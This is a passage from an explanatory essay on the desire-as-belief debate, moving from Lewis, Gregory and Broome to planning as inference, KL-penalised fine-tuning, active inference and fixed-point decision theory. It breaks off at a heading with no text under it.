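Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy. Whenever something has a desirability of 1/2 for the professor, we can find a proposition in which her credence is 1/2, such as that a fair coin will land heads, but that doesn't make her desire a belief about the coin. Hájek and Pettit therefore look for theories of ethics that identify the right proposition. On one of these, "A is good" means "I approve of A". The objection is that if the professor then calls the appointment good and her colleague calls it bad, they don't disagree, because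 each is only describing their own attitude. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who assume they have similar minds can treat a difference in attitudes as a sign that someone has gone wrong.

The more serious problem for a reduction is that a belief about what I approve of is a belief about what I want. It can't explain wanting, because there has to be an attitude for the belief to be about. Hájek and Pettit come close to conceding this at the end of their paper, where they suggest that when Hume separated desires from beliefs, he meant beliefs about a world that doesn't depend on our desires. Their proposal preserves that separation.

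Those who equate desiring something with believing it good could also adopt an account of rightness that does not depend on the agent's desires. Some consequentialists hold that the right act is the one the agent can expect to lead to the most good, where goodness is the same for everyone. Which act is right then depends only on her credences. But an agent who knows her own credences would usually be certain which act was right. She would give that act a credence of 1 and the others 0, though she might want to do the second-best act almost as much.

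### Desires as beliefs about reasons

Alex Gregory's book *Desire as Belief* (2021) defends a less formal version of the proposal, that to want to do something is to believe that you have a reason to do it. This would explain why we can ask people to justify what they want, as we ask them to justify what they believe. It also easily accounts for conflicting desires. The professor has some reason to vote for Neiss and some reason to vote for Meane, so she can want to do both, even though she believes only one would be best.

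One objection to Gregory's view is that people often believe they have a reason to do something that they don't want to do. But what people say is not always reliable evidence of what they want. *How verbal reports of desire may mislead* gives the example of someone who denies that she wants to go to work. She means that she gets no pleasure from her job, and if pressed she would admit that she wants to go in order to pay the rent. A Humean can give the same explanation, which is much like Lewis's distinction between warm and cold desires. So the example helps Gregory answer the objection but gives us no reason to prefer his view. The depressed woman who believes that she ought to visit her father but feels no inclination to go is harder to explain, because she might deny wanting to go however hard we pressed her.

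Some desires also don't seem to involve a belief about reasons. A hungry dog wants its dinner, but it probably has no idea what a reason is. Someone who has given up smoking may crave a cigarette while believing that she has no reason to smoke one. A defender could say that relief from the craving is itself a weak reason, or that a craving is like an optical illusion, because something still looks like a reason after we have stopped believing that it is one. But the comparison with an illusion helps the Humean, because if she gives in and smokes, something other than a belief about her reasons has moved her.

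Switching from goodness to reasons doesn't automatically avoid Lewis's argument either. Suppose the strength of the professor's desire to vote for Meane equals the strength of reason she expects to have. If she thinks she has either no reason or a reason of strength 1, her desire again equals a single credence, and we could draw up the same table of four cases. She might reply that nobody has a reason to do what they have already done, so learning A changes her reasons. That amounts to rejecting invariance, though this seems more natural here because "I have a reason to vote for Meane" stops being true once the vote is over.

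### Desire as expected goodness

Other critics accept Lewis's proof but deny that anti-Humeans need the thesis he refuted. Campbell calls this the usual response and lists Broome, Weintraub and Daskal among those who have made it. Huw Price proposed the smallest change to the thesis in 1989, which is that V(A) = C(A°|A). On his proposal, the professor should want Meane to get the job to the degree that she would think it good if she knew he had got it. In the table, this credence is 1/2 both before and after the colleague's remark, and desirability in Jeffrey's theory would also stay the same.

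Lewis argued that Price's version is equivalent to V(A) = C(G|A), where G is the proposition that things turn out objectively well. On this view, every rational person wants G, and wants anything else only so far as it makes G more likely. Lewis did not try to refute this view, but called it "a form of anti-Humeanism, sure enough, but not the right form". It looks like an ordinary combination of belief and desire, except that everyone has to have the same basic desire.

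Campbell disagrees with the last point. He thinks the proposition that plays the role of G, which he calls H, can vary between rational agents, so people with all the same credences could still want different things. This makes the view more permissive, but it also means that someone's beliefs no longer determine what she wants, because that also depends on which proposition serves as her standard.

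Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, lets goodness come in degrees. Let G₀.₅ be the proposition that the world is good to degree 0.5, and so on for every other degree g. Then

V(A) = Σ g × C(G_g | A)

This is the *desire-as-expectation thesis*, that we should desire a thing as much as we expect it to be good. If the only degrees of goodness are 0 and 1, it reduces to the version with G.

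An example from Stefánsson and Bradley shows why degrees matter. You are sailing when two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good if Ann survived. On Lewis's version of the thesis, her survival therefore has a desirability close to 1, the top of the scale, so the survival of both can hardly be more desirable. Yet most people would think it about twice as desirable. With six friends in the water, keeping the values in proportion would mean that your credence that it would be good to save a given one could be no higher than your credence that a die will land on six. Causal decision theory doesn't help, because saving both is about twice as valuable on that theory too.

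Broome's version avoids this difficulty. Suppose the world is good to degree 1 if both Ann and Bob survive, 0.5 if only one does and 0 if neither does, and you think Bob has a 1 in 10 chance of surviving whatever happens to Ann. Then Ann's survival has a desirability of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55, and the survival of both has a desirability of 1. You can still be certain that Ann's survival would be good. Broome does not identify your desire with that belief, or with any other single belief about Ann. Williams thinks anti-Humeans will naturally want more than this, because they want to explain how someone can be moved by the belief that giving this money to charity would be good, and not just by beliefs about how good whole worlds are.

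Broome's thesis is consistent with decision theory, and Stefánsson and Bradley show why. If we sort all possible worlds by how desirable they are to the agent, and let G_g contain those with desirability g, Jeffrey's formula turns into Broome's, because the average desirability of the worlds in each group is g. (If we reset the zero point whenever she learns something, we have to sort the worlds again.) There may be a limit to how much we can add to the thesis, though. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that the thesis and three other conditions, which he considers reasonable, can hold together only in trivial cases.

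The proof of consistency also shows that the thesis may rule out very little. When we sort the worlds by the agent's own desires, every agent who fits Jeffrey's theory satisfies the thesis, including one who wants everybody to drown. For her, "good to degree 1" is only a label for the worlds she wants most, so using it to explain her desires would be circular. An anti-Humean therefore needs degrees of goodness that do not depend on what anyone wants. The thesis then becomes a real constraint, which the agent who wants everybody to drown violates unless she has strange beliefs about what is good.

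Stefánsson and Bradley suggest that these degrees could represent an objective ranking of worlds from worse to better. But a ranking does not determine how much better one world is than another, and those differences gave the two walkers reason to choose differently. The anti-Humean therefore also needs facts about those differences, or about which gambles between worlds are better.

Suppose two rescuers agree that it is best if both friends survive and worst if neither does. They can either save one friend, Ann, for certain or take an even chance of saving both or neither. One rescuer prefers to save Ann and the other prefers to take the chance, though they agree about every probability. An anti-Humean would say they have different beliefs about how good it is for one friend to survive, and at least one of them is mistaken. A Humean would say they simply want different things. Broome's equation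 fits both descriptions, as he intended. He thinks Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept it and disagree only about what makes a world good.

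## Goals written as probabilities in planning and active inference

Broome's equation leaves open what makes a world good. A robot's designer can avoid this question by giving the robot a reward to pursue. Some engineers write the reward as a probability, because the robot can then choose an act by the same kind of calculation it uses to work out where it is. Some neuroscientists think brains do something similar. On their theory, *active inference*, an animal expects the outcomes that suit it and acts to make its expectations come true. If they are right, desires might be beliefs after all, but about what will happen rather than what would be good.

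### Planning by assuming success

Engineers have been turning planning problems into inference problems for decades. According to *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?*, Cooper and Shachter did this early on by replacing the reward with an extra random variable. Maximising reward then meant making the desired observations as likely as possible.

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) gives the standard modern version. Each act either succeeds or fails, and its probability of success is e^r, where e is about 2.72 and r is the act's reward. (This requires every reward to be zero or less, which we can ensure by subtracting the highest reward from every reward, without changing any choice.) The planner assumes that it has succeeded, uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that it took each act, and chooses its acts with those probabilities.

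For example, a cyclist can ride to work along the river, which has a reward of 0, or along the main road, which has a reward of −1. Their probabilities of success are 1 and 0.37. If she is equally likely to take either route before we consider the rewards, the probability that she took the river, given that she succeeded, is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.37) = 0.73. So she should take the river on 73% of days and the road on 27%. In general, the policy is

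π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β)

Here π₀(a) is the prior probability of the act, and ∝ means that we rescale the results to add up to 1. The *temperature* β controls how much the rewards matter. It was 1 in the example, but at 0.1 the cyclist would almost never take the road.

Suppose her neighbour doesn't mind which way he goes, but has a habit of taking the river 73% of the time. His rewards are equal and his prior is uneven, yet his policy is the same as hers. Levine points out that we can always move an uneven prior into the reward. As long as the rewards stayed the same, we couldn't tell from a record of their journeys which of them had the preference and which had the habit. But if we doubled every reward, she would take the river 88% of the time and he would still take it 73% of the time.

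We can also replace discounting with a belief about the world. Rosa, who had to walk to a café for her coffee, discounted later rewards by 10% for each step of delay. Levine notes that an agent would assign the same values if it didn't discount at all but thought there was a 10% chance at each step that everything would end with no further reward. Rosa's values could therefore reflect either impatience or a belief that each step carries this risk.

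Emanuel Todorov reached a similar formula by supposing that an agent pays a cost for departing from its default behaviour. *Evaluation of linearly solvable Markov decision process with dynamic model learning* credits him with a setting in which the usual planning equation becomes linear, and so much easier to solve. In the version in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, the agent maximises its reward minus λ times the *KL divergence* of its policy from the default. The KL divergence of a distribution q from a distribution p is

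KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x))

The divergence between the cyclist's policy and her default is zero if the two are the same and positive otherwise. With λ = 1 and an even default, she scores −0.5 if she keeps to the default and −0.69 if she always takes the river. Her best score is −0.38, which she gets by taking the river 73% of the time. Her best policy approaches always taking the river as λ approaches zero, and approaches her default as λ grows without limit.

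Developers fine-tune language models in much the same way. They start with a model that gives a probability to every possible answer, and train it to get higher scores from a separate reward model, with a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model. Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley pointed out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that the ideal result follows the formula for π(a), with the starting model as the prior and the score as evidence. Without the penalty, the ideal result would be a model that gives only the highest-scoring answers. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafael Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the model's probabilities before and after training. If training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e, it has in effect given that answer a reward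 higher by β. This let them train models on people's comparisons of answers without a separate reward model. But the same trained model would correspond to different rewards if it had started from a different prior, so its probabilities alone do not determine what it has learned to value.

### Assuming good luck

The cyclist knows what each route is like, but when an act could turn out well or badly, supposing success also changes the planner's beliefs about the world. For example, one act might bring a certain reward of 1, and another an even gamble on 2 or 0. Both have an expected reward of 1. The planner gives the certain reward a weight of exp(1), or 2.72, and the gamble a weight of (exp(2) + exp(0))/2, or 4.19. It prefers the gamble because supposing success raises the probability of winning it from 0.5 to 0.88.

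A small chance of a large reward can therefore outweigh a large chance of disaster. An act with a 10% chance of a reward of 4 and a 90% chance of −3 has an expected reward of −2.3, but its weight is 5.5, about twice that of a guaranteed reward of 1.

Levine describes such a planner as assuming that it has some control over its luck. We could equally describe it as having accurate beliefs and a taste for risk, since an agent whose utility for a reward r is exp(r) ranks the acts in the same order. As with the Jeffrey-Bolker rotation, we cannot tell from the ranking whether the agent's beliefs or its values are unusual.

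Levine repairs the fault by letting the planner adjust only the probabilities of its own acts, while its probabilities about how the world responds stay fixed. Each act's weight is then the exponential of its expected reward (including the value of whatever it leads to), so the gamble and the certain reward both have a weight of 2.72. Levine grants that this departs somewhat from plain inference, though it is still a recognised kind of approximate inference. But someone now has to specify which of the planner's probabilities describe the world and which describe what to do, a distinction that writing the whole problem in probabilities had seemed to make unnecessary.

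*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) uses a simple problem to demonstrate another weakness of the repaired planner. An agent chooses repeatedly from a long list of acts. One always gives a reward of 1. Another gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent considers these equally likely. All the others give slightly less than 1. If the agent has enough turns left, it should try the uncertain act once, because compared with the act that always gives 1, it will at worst lose 3 on a single turn and at best gain an extra 1 on every turn.

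The planner rarely tries the unknown act, because its expected reward of 0 gives it a weight of 1, while every other act has a weight of about 2.72. If there are a hundred others, the planner chooses the unknown act with a probability of about 0.004, even though the planner's credence that this act is best is 1/2. The formula gives the unknown act the same weight as an act known to have a reward of 0, so the probabilities it produces are not credences about which act is best.

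O'Donoghue and colleagues measure how much each method loses compared with an agent that knew the answer from the start. The best possible method loses 1.5 on average. Thompson sampling, which chooses each act with probability equal to the agent's credence that it is best, loses 2. The planner's loss grows with the number of acts. In a harder test, the agent moves down a grid and gets a reward only if it goes right at every step, and each move right carries a small penalty. Thompson sampling copes with large grids, but the planner does not. O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that planning as inference often works well when exploration is not the main difficulty.

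They also recommend a modified version called K-learning, which averages the exponentials over every reward the agent thinks possible. The unknown act's weight is then (exp(2) + exp(−2))/2, or 3.76, which is more than any other act's. At a low enough temperature, the agent is almost sure to try it. This is the same kind of averaging that made the gamble look too attractive. Optimism is a mistake when a gamble depends on luck every time, but it is useful when a single try will show whether to continue.

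### Acting to make expectations true

Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed with many colleagues, takes the idea that goals are probabilities more literally. The agent has a *prior preference*, a probability distribution over observations that gives high probability to the ones that suit it. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, show how to obtain a utility function from this distribution, which they write p*:

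u(o) = ln p*(o)

If an animal's prior preference gives probability 0.9 to being warm and 0.1 to being cold, its utilities are the natural logs of these, −0.11 and −2.30. If there are finitely many outcomes, we can also turn utilities into a prior preference by taking the exponential of each utility and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

The agent favours acts with a low *expected free energy*, written G:

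G(a) = −Σ q(o|a) ln p*(o) − expected information gain

Here q(o|a) is the agent's credence that it will observe o if it does a. The sum is its expected utility, so a higher expected utility makes G lower. The information gain is how much the agent expects the observation to change its beliefs about hidden features of the world, measured as a KL divergence. The policy has the same form as the cyclist's, with −G in place of the reward.

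The information gain makes the agent curious. In a standard test, an agent enters a T-shaped maze with a reward of 1 in one arm and a penalty of −1 in the other. It has two moves and can't leave an arm after entering it. A cue at the bottom of the maze shows where the reward is. If the agent thinks both arms are equally likely to hold the reward, the cue has an information gain of ln 2 (about 0.69), so the agent looks at it first. Some supporters of active inference have argued that an agent maximising expected utility would be indifferent to the cue. Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, replies that such an agent would also look at the cue first if it considered both moves together, because guessing has an expected utility of 0 and looking first has an expected utility of 1.

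In the standard theory, information is valuable as a means to better choices. Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, makes the same point about any problem involving a series of decisions. Expected free energy also counts information the agent can never use, which amounts to giving the agent a preference about its own beliefs.

Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, support describing goals as expectations partly because they argue that reinforcement learning defines reward circularly. Someone goes to a café because coffee is rewarding, and coffee counts as rewarding because she goes to the café to get it. In active inference, a reward is just another observation, and its value depends on the agent, not the environment. The agent therefore needs no special reward signal from outside and can learn what to prefer.

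The complaint about circularity also applies to prior preferences if our only evidence that someone has a prior preference for coffee is that she keeps buying it. And decision theorists have always treated utility as belonging to the agent. But active inference has a biological explanation of where preferences come from. A mammal's blood usually stays close to a certain temperature, because mammals don't live long otherwise. Gershman describes active inference's assumption as a belief, supplied by evolution, that harmful states are improbable. An animal that gets cold has therefore observed something it did not expect. It could revise its expectation to remove the mismatch, but it shivers or moves into the sun instead.

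In active inference, an animal can reduce the mismatch between what it expects and what it observes by changing its expectations through perception or by changing the world through action. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. The theory therefore needs a way to determine which expectations the animal should revise when they turn out false and which it should keep.

### The dark room

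In *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark answered the objection that animals trying to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing in it would ever surprise them. They argued that whether an observation is surprising depends on the kind of creature that makes it. A creature that lived in the dark would not find the room surprising, but humans expect to eat, move about and see other people, so a human who stayed there would soon be in a very surprising state.

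This reply uses two meanings of surprise. In active inference, the surprise of an observation is minus the natural logarithm of its probability. Someone who has sat in a dark room for an hour is practically certain that she will see darkness next, so by her own forecast its surprise is close to zero. If her prior preference gives darkness a probability of only 0.01, its surprise by that standard is 4.6. She has a reason to leave only if the theory calculates surprise from her prior preference instead of her forecast.

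So the dark-room problem does not refute active inference, but the reply to it relies on a distribution that already includes what the animal wants. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) accept a similar conclusion about artificial agents in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*. They write that minimising free energy does not produce goals by itself, and that someone has to specify a suitable prior preference.

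The information gain gives the agent another reason to leave, since there is little to learn in a dark room. But this reason would disappear once the agent had nothing left to learn outside. After that, its prior preference would determine whether it returned to the room.

### Matching a distribution or maximising a utility

Suppose a student has a prior preference p* of 0.9 for curry and 0.1 for salad, and can set the probability of getting each for lunch. She could maximise her expected utility, which is the expected value of ln p*, or minimise the KL divergence of her lunch probabilities from p*. The KL divergence equals minus the expected utility, minus the *entropy* of her lunch probabilities, which measures how unpredictable her lunch is.

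| Chance of curry | Expected utility | Entropy | KL divergence from 0.9/0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |

She has curry every day if she maximises expected utility, but has salad one day in ten if she minimises the KL divergence. Sajid and colleagues grant that we can read a reward as the logarithm of a prior preference, or the reverse, but insist that matching a distribution differs from maximising a reward.

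The matching student prefers a 90% chance of curry and a 10% chance of salad to getting either for certain. This conflicts with expected utility theory, in which a lottery can never be better than its best prize. She violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, because how much she wants a slightly higher chance of salad depends on how predictable her lunch already is.

Minimising expected free energy, G, can amount to either objective. If the agent's observations fully reveal the state of the world, its information gain equals the entropy of the outcomes, and minimising G means minimising the KL divergence. The student learns something each day when she sees what is on her plate. If observations reveal nothing about the hidden state, the information gain is zero, and minimising G means maximising expected utility.

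John Wentworth gave a different interpretation of maximising in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021). An efficient code gives shorter descriptions to more probable outcomes. An outcome with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and an outcome with probability 1/4 takes two. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of −1, −2 and −2. Raising 2 to the power of each utility gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the descriptions take 1, 2 and 2 bits. The agent maximises its expected utility by making the description of the world as short as possible on average. It therefore brings about the first outcome for certain, which takes 1 bit, whereas matching the three probabilities would take 1.5 bits on average.

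Wentworth divides the expected code length into the entropy of the outcomes the agent brings about and their KL divergence from the distribution behind the code. A utility maximiser minimises the sum, so it will accept a larger divergence if that lowers the entropy by more. This holds for any utility function that we can turn into a probability distribution. Infinitely many outcomes of equal utility, for example, would need equal probabilities, which could not add up to 1.

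The code must also stay fixed. If the agent could choose a new code whenever its beliefs changed, it could shorten the description by becoming certain of anything, however bad. So the code contains the agent's values, and we can't infer it from the agent's credences. The agent's choices don't determine the code either. If we double the three utilities, the agent still chooses the first outcome for certain, but the code's probabilities become 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

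### A choice between snack lotteries

In *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) tested whether people choose like the matching student. They asked 20 people to choose repeatedly between two lotteries, each containing one or more snacks that the person neither strongly liked nor strongly disliked. At the end, each person would get a snack drawn with equal chances from one of the lotteries they had chosen. The participants had not eaten for at least three and a half hours, so they were likely to care about the result.

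Someone who maximises expected utility should not care how many snacks a lottery contains, as long as they are equally good on average. Someone who minimises KL divergence should prefer the lottery with more snacks, because its outcome has higher entropy. A lottery with one snack has an entropy of 0, while a lottery with four different, equally likely snacks has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. In half the trials, the two lotteries had similar expected utilities but different entropies.

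Schwartenbeck and colleagues found that both expected utility and entropy helped to predict people's choices, even after controlling for risk, measured as the variance of the utilities. They compared a statistical model that included entropy with one that did not. The model with entropy had a 0.99 probability of being the more common one in the population, or 0.92 when they used only the trials designed to separate the two. They also fitted a full active inference model and an expected utility model to the choices. In trials where active inference predicted a clear preference and expected utility predicted the opposite preference or an almost random choice, people chose as active inference predicted 75% of the time.

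In a second experiment, 19 people chose between sets of one to four colours and then saw a square in a colour picked at random from the set they chose. They again tended to choose the set with more colours, although they had nothing to gain.

The experiments are good evidence that people sometimes like variety for its own sake, at least when the stakes are low. Schwartenbeck and colleagues describe this as keeping one's options open, but chance determined which snack participants got, so they had no further choice. They may have enjoyed not knowing which snack they would get, or a larger selection may have seemed more generous. An economist could include either in the utility function by counting "a snack I couldn't predict" as a different outcome from the same snack chosen in advance.

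The results also do not show that the participants' preferences were beliefs. The active inference model fits better because it adds entropy to expected utility, and we could add the same term to an ordinary utility function without calling anything a prior. *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization* cites the experiment in favour of surprise minimisation, but describes that principle as an extension of utility maximisation, not its opposite.

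### Whether this reduces value or renames it

Gershman argues that writing utility as the logarithm of a probability gives only a "notational variant" of the standard theory if the utilities and probabilities correspond. He notes that we can always make them correspond by choosing suitable probabilities. Lewis made a similar objection to easy ways of saving the desire-as-belief thesis, because finding a credence that equals a desire does not make the desire a belief.

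The claim would be more substantial if prior preferences were the credences that agents actually have. Gershman gives a reason to doubt that they are. Someone born into poverty may think it very probable that she will lack basic goods, even though she does not want to lack them.

The mathematical models allow for such a person by keeping her forecast q separate from her prior preference p*. But then two agents can make identical forecasts about every act and still want different things if their prior preferences differ. A complete account of their ordinary credences would not include what they want. The prior preference also passes Smith's test for a desire, because it persists when the agent observes that the world doesn't match it.

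Some supporters of active inference make the stronger claim that expected utility theory is a special case of it, which Kuhn calls the *subsumption thesis*. To compare the two, he considers an agent that maximises expected utility but can deliberate only to a limited extent, measured by the KL divergence between its probabilities before and after deliberation. Kuhn finds that this agent chooses the same acts as an active inference agent if it can observe the whole state of the world. If it can observe only part of the state, its objective has an additional entropy term, which makes it keep more options open.

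Even the exact match requires assumptions. Kuhn assumes, as active inference does, that the agent's actions don't change the distribution of preferred states. The two agents must also get their preferences from the same numbers. Supporters of active inference often calculate a prior preference directly from rewards, whereas economists first apply a utility function to the rewards to represent different attitudes to risk.

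Kuhn's example is a paraglider who can climb one of two mountains. She has a 60% chance of reaching the top of a mountain 1 km high, or a 40% chance of reaching the top of one 1.5 km high. Otherwise she ends up in a chasm, at a height of 0. If the reward is the height, both climbs have an expected reward of 0.6 and the same entropy, so an active inference agent is indifferent. An economist can represent a cautious paraglider by using the square root of the height as her utility. The lower mountain then has an expected utility of 0.6 and the higher one 0.49. We could get the same choice from active inference by basing the prior preference on the square root too, but the prior preference would then encode her personal utility function. Kuhn doubts that this fits the philosophy behind active inference, which is supposed to explain behaviour without appealing to subjective values.

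Torresan and colleagues also find that prior preferences act much like rewards. They trained agents to cross a grid of nine squares from the top left to the bottom right. Some agents had a "hard" preference, with nearly all the probability on a single square, and others had a "soft" one that gave more probability to squares nearer the goal. For half the agents of each kind, the preference also changed at each step to mark out a route, which Torresan and colleagues call goal shaping. They trained ten agents with each of the four combinations for 200 episodes.

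All the agents with hard preferences and a marked route succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards. Those with soft preferences and a marked route learned more slowly and sometimes failed later. Without a marked route, agents of both kinds took longer and made more mistakes, but they found all six shortest paths and learned more about the grid. Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might cope better than those with a marked route if something blocked a path. Marking the route turns means into ends, because the agent prefers to be on each square of the route at a particular time and doesn't need to discover that those squares lead to the goal.

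The agents without a marked route also sometimes favoured plans that didn't lead to the goal, because the agents had hardly tried these plans and didn't know where they led. Suppose an agent's prior preference gives 0.92 to the goal and 0.01 to each of the other eight squares. A plan that the agent knows will end on a wrong square has a KL divergence of 4.6 from this preference, where lower is better. If the agent thinks the plan is equally likely to end on any of the nine squares, the divergence is only 1.9. Most of this advantage comes from the agent's uncertainty rather than from the 1 in 9 chance of success. This can encourage useful exploration, but it also means that the evaluation of a plan doesn't separate how much the agent prefers the outcome from how uncertain it is about the outcome.

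One way to make a prior preference more like a belief is to let the agent learn it from experience. Sajid and colleagues did this with agents on a simulated frozen lake. In the version without rewards, the agents explored and came to prefer the outcomes they had learned to reach. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that, in reinforcement learning terms, an agent may settle into behaviour that minimises reward.

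If a preference really is a belief about what usually happens, an animal that spent a hard winter outdoors would gradually come to expect the cold, and so to prefer it. People do sometimes lower their hopes to fit their circumstances, but many who have been poor all their lives still want to escape poverty. To represent them, active inference has to stop evidence from changing some prior preferences. Richard Ngo has criticised its reliance on fixed optimistic beliefs. A prior preference that stays the same however often a person is disappointed guides her as a desire would, but it does not respond to evidence as a belief should.

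## Beliefs that bring about what they predict

Some beliefs are better candidates than prior preferences for the role of desires, because they come true when people hold them. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2013) gives the example of Bob, who is about to leap across a chasm. Confidence helps him so much that his chance of success always equals his credence that he will succeed, whether that is 0.3 or 0.9. Any credence he adopts will be accurate, so he can't use evidence to choose between them.

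Ordinary actions may work in a similar way. The AXRP podcast episode *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024) explains that in active inference, someone who predicts that she will soon be holding a cup of tea can make the prediction true by using her hands. In *Agents as webs of beliefs*, Richard Ngo bases a general model of agents on this idea. He treats an action as a belief that its holder expects to come true because she holds it. If she believes that she will move her arm, her nervous system responds by moving it. An agent would then need no separate list of possible actions, though it is less clear whether it could also do without values.

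### Intention as a belief about oneself

J. David Velleman defended a similar view in *Practical Reflection* (1989). He argued that an intention is a belief about what one will do, and that it makes itself true because people want to understand their own behaviour. Someone who is walking up Fifth Avenue and can't remember why will probably stop until she remembers. A student who believes she is about to go to the library would be puzzled to find herself heading for the park, so she has a motive to go to the library as she expected.

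The main objection is that forming such a belief looks like wishful thinking. Before the student makes up her mind, she may have no more evidence that she will go to the library than that she will go to the park. Paul Grice had already raised this difficulty in *Intention and Uncertainty* (1971). Velleman answered that we need evidence for our beliefs because they might otherwise be false. He argued that the student is free to form either belief, since whichever one she forms will be true. Critics reply that evidence which arrives only after she has formed a belief can't justify forming it.

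Even if Velleman's answer succeeds, his theory depends on desires. The student's evidence allows both beliefs, so something else has to explain why she forms the one about the library. Her belief would also have no effect on her if she did not want to understand what she was doing. Velleman accepted both points and defined intentions as self-fulfilling expectations motivated by a desire for their fulfilment. This reduces intention, but not desire, to a kind of belief.

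People can also intend to do something without expecting to do it. Michael Bratman gave the example of an absent-minded man who intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home but doubts that he will remember. Even more commonly, people expect to do something without intending to, as when an insomniac expects to lie awake.

The online essay *On decision-prediction fixed points* claims that weakness of will is a failure to predict oneself. On this view, an agent that modelled its own thinking well enough could not predict one act and then perform another, so predicting an act would be the same as deciding on it. In the discussion of the essay, a critic objected that someone can know exactly what she will do and still wish she would do something else. A smoker may correctly predict that she will smoke tonight but want not to, and we can't describe her problem without mentioning a desire as well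 as a prediction.

### Choosing among accurate beliefs

Abram Demski has described a decision theory for agents whose beliefs affect the world. It is called FixDT, short for fixed-point decision theory, and he credits the ideas mainly to Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat. The theory starts with a function b, which gives the probabilities that would be correct if the agent had credences p. The agent then has to meet two requirements:

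1. Its credences must be accurate once it holds them, so b(p) = p. Credences that meet this requirement are a *fixed point*.
2. Among the fixed points, it must choose one with the highest expected utility.

Suppose a robot's motor responds to the robot's credence p that the motor will turn on. The chance that it does turn on is b(p) = 3p² − 2p³.

| Robot's credence that the motor will turn on | Chance that it turns on |
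|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1 |

The fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1. The robot adopts a credence of 1 if it wants the motor on, and the motor turns on; it adopts a credence of 0 if it wants the motor off. But if the chance of rain is 0.6 whatever the robot believes, then 0.6 is the only fixed point for its credence in rain, and it has nothing to choose. FixDT can therefore treat actions and ordinary beliefs alike, and the things an agent can do are just the parts of the world that respond to its credences.

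Some functions have no fixed point. If an engineer turned the motor on whenever the robot's credence was below 1/2 and off otherwise, no credence would be accurate. FixDT excludes this by requiring b to be continuous. The chance can drop steeply from 1 to 0 as the credence passes 1/2, but it can't jump, so some credence near 1/2 must match it. Demski defends the requirement as a limit on how precisely an agent can know itself.

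Replacing the robot's credences with proofs would cause worse trouble. Löb's theorem shows that if a system can prove "if I can prove X, then X is true", it can prove X. A robot whose motor responded to its proofs might therefore prove that it would turn the motor on merely because it knew how the motor worked. *On decision-prediction fixed points* points out that there are many statements of this kind, and that they could lead an agent to contradictory beliefs. Ngo expects that Garrabrant inductors, reasoners that assign credences to statements about their own credences, could accept that a belief would make itself true without having this problem.

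FixDT weakens the distinction between belief and action, but not the distinction between belief and value. Suppose that Bob wants to cross the chasm and his otherwise identical twin wants to fall in. They agree about how confidence affects the chance of success, and both know that whatever credence they adopt will be accurate. Bob should be certain that he will succeed, and his twin should be certain that he will fail. Their beliefs differ only because they want different things.

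### What trying things out can't reveal

An agent that follows FixDT has to learn which parts of the world it controls. In the standard theory, someone can try an act she expects to fail and see what happens. But the robot can't try out a credence of 1 if its present hypotheses imply that this credence would be wrong, because FixDT allows only credences the robot considers accurate.

For example, suppose the robot gives equal weight to two hypotheses about its motor. One is the true function, 3p² − 2p³. The other is that the chance of the motor turning on is always half the robot's credence, p/2. When the robot averages the two, the only fixed point is 0, so it becomes certain that the motor will stay off, and the motor stays off. Both hypotheses predicted this, so the robot learns nothing about which is true, however often it repeats the experiment. Another fixed point exists only if the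 robot gives the true hypothesis a weight of at least 0.8.

A critic compared this to never discovering that some absurd ritual would bring about utopia, since no sensible agent would try the ritual either. Demski accepted the comparison but still thought this was a disappointing limit on FixDT. The problem seems worse in the robot's case, because turning on a motor is an ordinary thing to try.

Some fixed points are also harder to learn than others. If the robot's credence is 0.6, the motor turns on 65% of the time. Correcting its credence to 0.65 raises the chance to about 0.72, and further corrections take it towards 1. From 0.4, the same process leads to 0. The points 0 and 1 attract nearby credences, while 0.5 repels them. Demski argues that an agent can learn an attracting fixed point because, near it, any hypothesis that pushes towards it keeps gaining support from experience. Near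 a repelling point, the hypotheses that push away gain support instead, even though that point may be the best one available.

Demski considers biasing the agent's probabilities towards good outcomes, a remedy borrowed from active inference. He imagines a news network whose forecasts of bank runs help to cause them. Runs usually exceed the network's forecasts by about 5%, so honest corrections keep raising the forecasts. The executives tell the reporters to reduce every forecast by 10%. But viewers who notice the bias can add the 10% back, and the figures are no longer honest probabilities. The bias could instead be built into the motor, so that it turned on more readily when this would be good for the robot. The motor would then need information about what was good, and would make part of the decision.

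### Drives and anchors

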